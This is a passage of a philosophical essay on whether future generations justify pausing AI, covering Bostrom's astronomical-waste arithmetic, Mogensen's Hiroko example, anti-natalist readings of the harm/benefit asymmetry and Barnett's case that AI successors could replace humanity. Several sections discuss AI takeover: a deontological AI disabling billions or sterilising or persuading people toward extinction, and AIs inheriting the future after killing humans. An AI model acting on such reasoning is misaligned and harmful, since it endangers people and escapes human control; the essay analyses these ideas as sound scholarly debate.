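Frick has also compared well-being to keeping a promise. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, we might have reason to make people happy if they exist, but no reason to create them so that they can be happy. *Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that breaking a promise is bad while keeping one is only neutral, so making a promise and keeping it is no better than making none. If well-being worked like that, even a wonderful life would be only neutral. This is a serious problem for the comparison, but it doesn't affect the idea that humanity is worth keeping for its own sake.

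### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom used to make the missing generations central to the argument. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support 10¹⁰ people, there would be room for 10²³. Each second's delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if the people were computer simulations.

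Bostrom concludes from this that lowering extinction risk matters more than haste, even though the argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of the whole future, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should therefore accept a delay of ten million years for that reduction.

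By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. When the comparison counted only people now alive, and assumed that the pause would let 60 million of them die, the pause had to lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom's newer paper recommends much shorter delays largely because it leaves out future people, who were the older paper's subject. In 2003 he had already written that utilitarians who care only about people who exist or will exist should put more emphasis on speed.

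He calls the lost lives an "opportunity cost", which fits a benefit withheld better than a harm done. But his figures are so large that the doing/allowing asymmetry hardly matters. Even if lost benefits counted for only a tenth as much as equal harms, 10²³ missing lives would weigh as much as 10²² deaths. Such figures don't always favour a pause. If building the AI reduced the total risk of extinction by two percentage points, a utilitarian would have to build it, whatever share of the remaining risk came from it.

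Owen Clifton raises a different objection in a paper publicised by Queen's University. Losing a utopian future seems terrible in a way that losing a dystopian one does not, even though a dystopia with enough people could contain more happiness overall. If so, total happiness can't fully explain why extinction matters. The objection applies well to AI because a launch could lead to a vast, unpleasant future or to extinction.

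### Hiroko's children

Even if the loss is that large, it may not follow that anyone has a duty to prevent it. Greaves and MacAskill have suggested that when enough value is at stake, constraints and personal freedoms tend to become insignificant by comparison, and we ought simply to do whatever is best. Mogensen (2019) calls this the Stakes Principle and rejects it in *Staking our future*.

His main example, which Rhys Southan summarises for the Global Priorities Institute, is a woman called Hiroko, who will be equally content with or without a child. It seems permissible for her to have a mildly happy child rather than none, and to have no child rather than a gloriously happy one. Now suppose she can choose any of the three. If she may choose no child over the gloriously happy one, and the mildly happy child over none, it is hard to see why she may not choose the mildly happy child over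 the gloriously happy one. They would be different children, so her choice would be worse for nobody. Repeated until the end of time, such choices would leave the world mildly happy when it could have been gloriously happy.

One might resist the last step, because an act can be permissible beside one alternative and wrong once a better one is added. A man may stay out of a burning house because going in is dangerous, but if he goes in, he shouldn't carry out one child and leave another whom he could have carried just as easily. Mogensen can answer that the child left in the house has a claim to be rescued, while Hiroko's gloriously happy child has no claim to be born. Parfit's two medical programmes are more of a problem for him, because nobody there has a claim to be born either, yet the authorities seem to have as much reason to run the programme that changes which children are born as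 the one that treats them.

Mogensen explains Hiroko's freedom with a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. Some reasons require us to act, while others only justify acting. You may break an important promise in order to save a stranger at great risk to yourself, although nobody could have demanded that you take the risk. The reason to save the stranger has a lot of justifying strength and little requiring strength. The reason to create a wonderfully happy future may be an extreme case, with vast justifying strength and no requiring strength.

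Mogensen's argument is about making future people happier rather than about how many there will be, but Hiroko's freedom to have no child suggests that it also applies to extinction. If it does, the interests of possible people do not give governments a duty to pause AI. Those interests may still help to justify a pause that other people have reason to complain about. If a pause delays a cure and a patient dies waiting for it, she has a complaint, but the government might justify the pause to her family by saying that it was protecting an immense future.

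Developers could use the same defence and say they endanger people now for the sake of a glorious civilisation, but it works less well for them. The summary suggests that the far future might justify neglecting some of our duties to help people alive today, and killing people normally takes much more justification than failing to help them. So even if reasons based on the far future don't require anyone to do anything, they may favour a pause over building, provided the pause only allows the patients to die.

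### A ban on harm that favours an empty world

A life contains pain as well as pleasure, and whoever creates it helps to cause both. So if doing harm is much worse than failing to benefit, creating people starts to look wrong. Supporters of a pause may find this argument less welcome.

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro sets out an argument against procreation while asking whether AI systems would be safe if their makers gave them a non-consequentialist morality. On this argument, procreation both harms and benefits a person by causing them to exist and feel pains and pleasures. By the harm/benefit asymmetry, a harmful act is impermissible unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms. The benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms, so procreation is impermissible.

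The philosopher David Benatar reaches the same conclusion, known as anti-natalism, by arguing that most lives are very bad. The argument here applies even to lives with far more good than bad. Suppose a life contains 80 units of good and 20 of bad. If harms count double, the life scores 80 − 40, or 40, and creating it is fine. If they count five times as much, it scores 80 − 100, or −20, and creating it is wrong. But harms must count more than five times as much as benefits before we should stop the jeep in Rescue. Anyone who applies the same weight to procreation should have children only if they expect the children's lives to contain more than five times as much good as bad.

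The argument also has a contractualist version, on which we may not impose serious harm on people without their consent. Nobody consents to being born, but staying childless violates nobody's rights.

None of this permits killing everyone, since the constraint forbids killing. But D'Alessandro doubts that a powerful AI would stop at refusing to help. Some philosophers think we may violate a few rights now to prevent ourselves from violating many more later. On that view, an AI that expected people to use it to settle the galaxy might prefer disabling 10¹⁰ people to helping create 10²³. A more scrupulous AI might sterilise people or talk them out of having children, and it might need to persuade only a few leaders. On Finneron-Burns's view, there is no obvious objection to a voluntary extinction. D'Alessandro thinks it could still be a tragedy if a superhumanly persuasive system brought it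 about, as a suicide under social pressure can be.

Human developers face a milder form of the same difficulty. Those who hope that AI will help humanity spread through space are proposing to create enormous numbers of people, all of whom will suffer to some degree. A pause would also lead to the creation of many such people if it makes a long future more likely. A sufficiently strict ban on doing harm would therefore count against both building and pausing, and would be best satisfied if humanity died out peacefully.

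D'Alessandro considers weakening the asymmetry so that a harm counts only twice as much as an equal benefit. That would make most procreation permissible, but he worries that the theory would begin to look like consequentialism. It would also permit driving the jeep over the man on the road.

He also accepts Unruh's answer to the paralysis argument, that the reason against doing harm loses its extra strength when an act raises nobody's risk beforehand. That answer doesn't obviously apply to procreation. About as many people will die on the roads whether or not you drive to the supermarket, but a couple who stay childless prevent all the pain their child would have felt. To use Unruh's answer, one has to add that the child was never in a safer position from which her parents moved her. This seems true, but the same point made it hard to say that building raises Omar's risk.

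It seems better to ask whether the person harmed also gets the benefits. The jeep crushes one man to save five others, whereas a child's pains and pleasures all belong to the child. Parents may teach her to ride a bicycle without first checking that the fun will outweigh the grazed knees by more than five to one. So the asymmetry can be strong between people and weak within a single life, in which case it doesn't forbid creating people whose lives will probably be good. It can still count against a developer whose system would give some people wonderful lives by ruining other people's.

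### If AI inherits the future

In 2003, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically curtail its potential. An AI that killed every human might do neither, because it would itself be intelligent and have originated on Earth, and it might go on to spread through the galaxy.

Matthew Barnett thinks this undermines the usual utilitarian case for delay. Unlike an asteroid that wiped out complex life on Earth, an AI takeover would leave a civilisation of AIs behind. If their lives could be as valuable as ours, an impartial utilitarian has no reason to prefer a human future. He compares their arrival to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, and suspects that people who find it uniquely catastrophic are favouring their own species. He agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the people alive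 at the time. But if they are who matters, he says, their interest in longer and healthier lives favours faster AI development unless the risk is fairly high.

Barnett accepts that one could make a utilitarian case for delay by showing that AIs wouldn't be conscious, or would want things that produce less well-being. He thinks hardly anyone has shown this. When a reader replied that an AI civilisation might be worth much less than ours, he said that it might equally be worth much more, and that we should suspend judgement until we have better evidence.

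In ordinary generational replacement, the young don't kill the old, so the comparison leaves out what most people would object to. A non-consequentialist would say that creating happy successors doesn't excuse killing people, just as having a baby doesn't excuse murder. On Frick's view, much depends on what counts as humanity. Finneron-Burns complains in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use the word in many different ways. The AIs are not a continuation of humanity if the word means our species, but perhaps they are if it means a civilisation that reasons and makes art.

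Barnett is addressing utilitarians, however, and they need an answer in utilitarian terms. One answer is that even a small doubt about the value of our AI successors is enough to justify a long delay. Suppose we expected an AI civilisation to be worth 99% as much as a human one. Replacing us would then reduce the expected value of the future by 1%. On Bostrom's arithmetic, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 100,000 years.

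Barnett can reply that the successors might just as well be worth 101% as much. But that uncertainty is a reason to find out before making an irreversible change. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by spending ten years of a billion-year future on research into whether AIs can be conscious and what they would want. It therefore makes sense to suspend judgement about the successors and still rush to create them only if those ten years were likely to teach us very little, or to leave the work to someone worse. Barnett has pressed both of these doubts about a pause in other work.
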